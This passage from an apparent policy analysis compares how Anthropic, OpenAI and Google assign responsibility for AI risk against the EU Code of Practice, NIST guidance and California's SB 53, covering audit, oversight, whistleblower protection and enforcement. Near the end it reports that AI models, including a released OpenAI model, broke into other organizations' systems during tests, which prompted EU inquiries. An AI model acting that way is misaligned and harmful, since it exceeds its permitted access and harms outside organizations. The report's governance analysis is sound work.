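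Schuett also suggests that AI companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety or governance teams, because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. That advice looks dated, because safety staff now produce much of the evidence on severe risks, and a risk department that lacked their expertise could do little more than check paperwork. Companies would do better to keep safety staff in the second line, under an executive who does not run research or products.

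### Signs of internal audit at the three companies

Google has the clearest starting point for internal audit of AI risk. Schuett, citing Alphabet's 2022 annual filing among others, wrote that the big technology companies all seem to have internal auditors, but that these teams often neglect AI's risks to society. Alphabet could assign a few of its auditors to the Frontier Safety Framework without creating a new department.

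Anthropic's nearest equivalents to internal audit are a yearly outside check on whether it followed the RSP's main procedures and a stress-testing team whose job is to show how the company's alignment methods could fail. Schuett mentions that team as a possible model for auditors who test for deception, but Anthropic does not appear to have said that the team reports to the board, as internal auditors would. Anthropic has needed an audit committee since its listing in November, and that committee would be a natural body for safety auditors to report to.

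OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes security audits and certification under ISO 27001, an information security standard. OpenAI also conducts legal and compliance reviews of its risk management, but the framework does not mention an internal audit function.

When Schuett wrote his paper on internal audit, public information suggested that no frontier developer had an internal audit function. He also found no board risk committees, but Anthropic and OpenAI now have committees of that kind, and the companies may have hired auditors since then too. In December 2025, however, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks.

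### The European Code's four responsibilities

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's (2025) Code of Practice, published in July, gives providers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

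In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The Code divides the work into four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | Who should hold it under the Code | Nearest advice from NIST | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | Organizations can set up board committees (GOVERN 2.3, Playbook) | A committee or similar body is the standard arrangement, not an optional extra |
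| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | Executives take responsibility for risk decisions (GOVERN 2.3, core) | The people whose work creates the risk manage it, including the response to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who is not responsible for research or product development | Separate management for development and testing (GOVERN 2.1, Playbook) | The separation extends to the executive level |
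| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function or equivalent | Defined roles for audit functions (GOVERN 2.1, Playbook); periodic review (GOVERN 1.5, core) | Somebody tells the board whether the controls are adequate |

The rule on support and monitoring goes furthest beyond NIST. A company could follow NIST's suggestion by giving its testers their own manager, even if that manager reported to the head of research. Under the Code, an executive outside research and product development would also have to monitor how the company handles risk. The chief executive could still approve a release over that person's objections, so the Code, like NIST, leaves the decision with the business.

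A signatory that follows all the arrangements in the table, as appropriate to its risks, counts as having met the measure, but it can also divide the work differently and justify its choice. The underlying promise mentions internal auditors only "if available", so a company without them has not automatically broken the Code, though it may have to explain what it does instead.

Signatories also promise that their boards and executives will oversee the resources given to the people with these responsibilities, including staff, money, information and computing power. That could help OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose part-time directors have no known analysts of their own. If a signatory made a committee responsible for oversight but gave it nobody who could rerun a doubtful test, the Commission could reasonably ask how the committee's resources were sufficient.

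Commitment 8 also covers the company's culture. Its examples of a healthy culture include open challenge to risk decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Larkfield's bonus for releasing a model by the end of the quarter would be hard to reconcile with the second example. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's remaining safety staff are afraid to speak, as three dismissed colleagues have claimed, but anonymous surveys could show this.

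### How the companies answer the Code

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of its European safety framework. OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, provides the company's models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

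This formally answers the question of oversight, but the framework does not name the Irish directors or specify what evidence they receive before a launch and whether they can keep a model out of Europe. A subsidiary's board usually depends on the parent company for its appointments and information. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, would be a more convincing overseer. OpenAI does present material updates to the framework to both the committee and the Irish board.

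Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's law took effect, and uses it to comply with that law "and other regulatory requirements". Anthropic's announcement described how the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but did not mention who is responsible for what. Including cyberattacks is useful because Anthropic left them out of the main threats in its August Risk Report.

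If Anthropic relies on Kaplan, its chief science officer, for support and monitoring, it departs from the arrangement the Code describes, though another executive may be responsible for those tasks. Anthropic has also advertised for a compliance officer in Dublin, according to a job-board copy of the posting, *AI Compliance Officer*. That person would turn legal obligations into working procedures, but the title does not suggest that they would be one of the company's top executives.

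Google does not appear to have published a separate compliance framework. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the Code's measures with the companies' policies, it used the Frontier Safety Framework for Google. That document may also serve as Google's compliance framework, but its three sentences on governance contain very little about the four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
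|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board has a safety and risk committee, but the RSP gives it no task | The board of OpenAI Ireland in the EU; the SSC can halt releases | Not public |
| Ownership | The CEO and the RSO approve Risk Reports | The CEO or his designee accepts residual risk | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Support and monitoring | The RSO, who is also chief science officer, oversees the policy | Probably the head of safety | Not public |
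| Assurance | A yearly outside check of procedures | Legal and compliance reviews | Alphabet seems to have internal auditors, but the FSF gives them no role |

Google may have told the Commission more than it has told the public. Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted framework that describes how they allocate responsibility. They need to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

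### California's rules on governance and whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, though National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that some provisions start later. Large developers must publish a framework on catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows its procedures. It must also cover how the company weighs risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally.

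SB 53 therefore mainly requires companies to describe what they do. A company could give one executive control of both research and safety and still comply, provided it described the arrangement accurately. The Code is much more specific about what the arrangement should be.

The law's protection for whistleblowers is more substantial. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, this protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers must tell these employees about their rights. Large developers also need an internal process through which staff can report dangers or violations and receive updates on their reports. If a company retaliates, the employee can sue for a court order and recover legal fees. Once the employee makes an initial case, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, according to the law firm Steptoe.

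Larkfield's tester would clearly qualify, because her job is to assess a model's dangers. The OpenAI staff who noticed unusual activity while restoring a failed server might not, so a narrow definition could exclude people who happen to see the problem first. Companies can fix this themselves by offering everyone the same protection. Anthropic and OpenAI already do so in part by letting any employee report a breach of their voluntary policies.

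The Code lists non-retaliation as one example of a healthy culture, but the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter still thought Europe's existing legal protections for whistleblowers were too limited. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the AI Office to set up its own whistleblower channel with the option of anonymity.

### When advice becomes a duty

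NIST has no power over a company that describes its governance inaccurately. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about compliance with their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If Larkfield were subject to this law and published the head of training's conclusion without the second trial, the omission could become a legal problem for the whole company, which would give its chief executive a much stronger reason to hire someone to check the logs.

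A legal duty can also make companies more guarded, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Lawyers may therefore prefer a framework that names fewer people and sets fewer deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI have each separated their legal baseline from a more ambitious voluntary policy. Anthropic writes that its voluntary policy, the RSP, may serve some regulatory requirements but "is not designed to be comprehensive". The approval by two executives and the trust's role in marginal-risk cases are in the RSP, so departing from them would not necessarily breach the framework Anthropic wrote for California, unless that framework repeats them.

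OpenAI's separation is less clear. Because its legal framework refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance, a regulator could argue that OpenAI must follow the roles described there. If leadership approved a model without the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI could reply that the Preparedness Framework allows this. OpenAI would have a weaker defense if it falsely said in public that the group had reviewed a model.

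The law also gives regulators access to information that the public lacks. Under the Code, a signatory's report on a model must explain how the signatory decided to go ahead, and the AI Office must normally have the unredacted report by the time the model goes on sale. The signatory must also keep track of key decisions about systemic risk and provide that information on request. "We decided" would be a poor answer to an official who asked which executive accepted the risk and what the advisers recommended, though it may satisfy readers of a company blog.

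### Europe's powers and the reported investigations

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026), the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, which would get a board's attention more reliably than California's $1 million fine.

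By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that models had broken into other organizations' systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A formal investigation would not by itself mean that either company had broken the law.

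Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). That argument looks stronger for OpenAI's unreleased research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells and which carried out part of the attack. The Code covers a model's development as well as its sale, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the scope of the AI Act.

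If the exemption does not apply, investigators can check whether companies kept specific promises in the Code. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must also reassess their frameworks early if an incident suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. Managing the response to serious incidents is part of risk ownership, so the Commission could ask each company which executive was responsible for that response in July.
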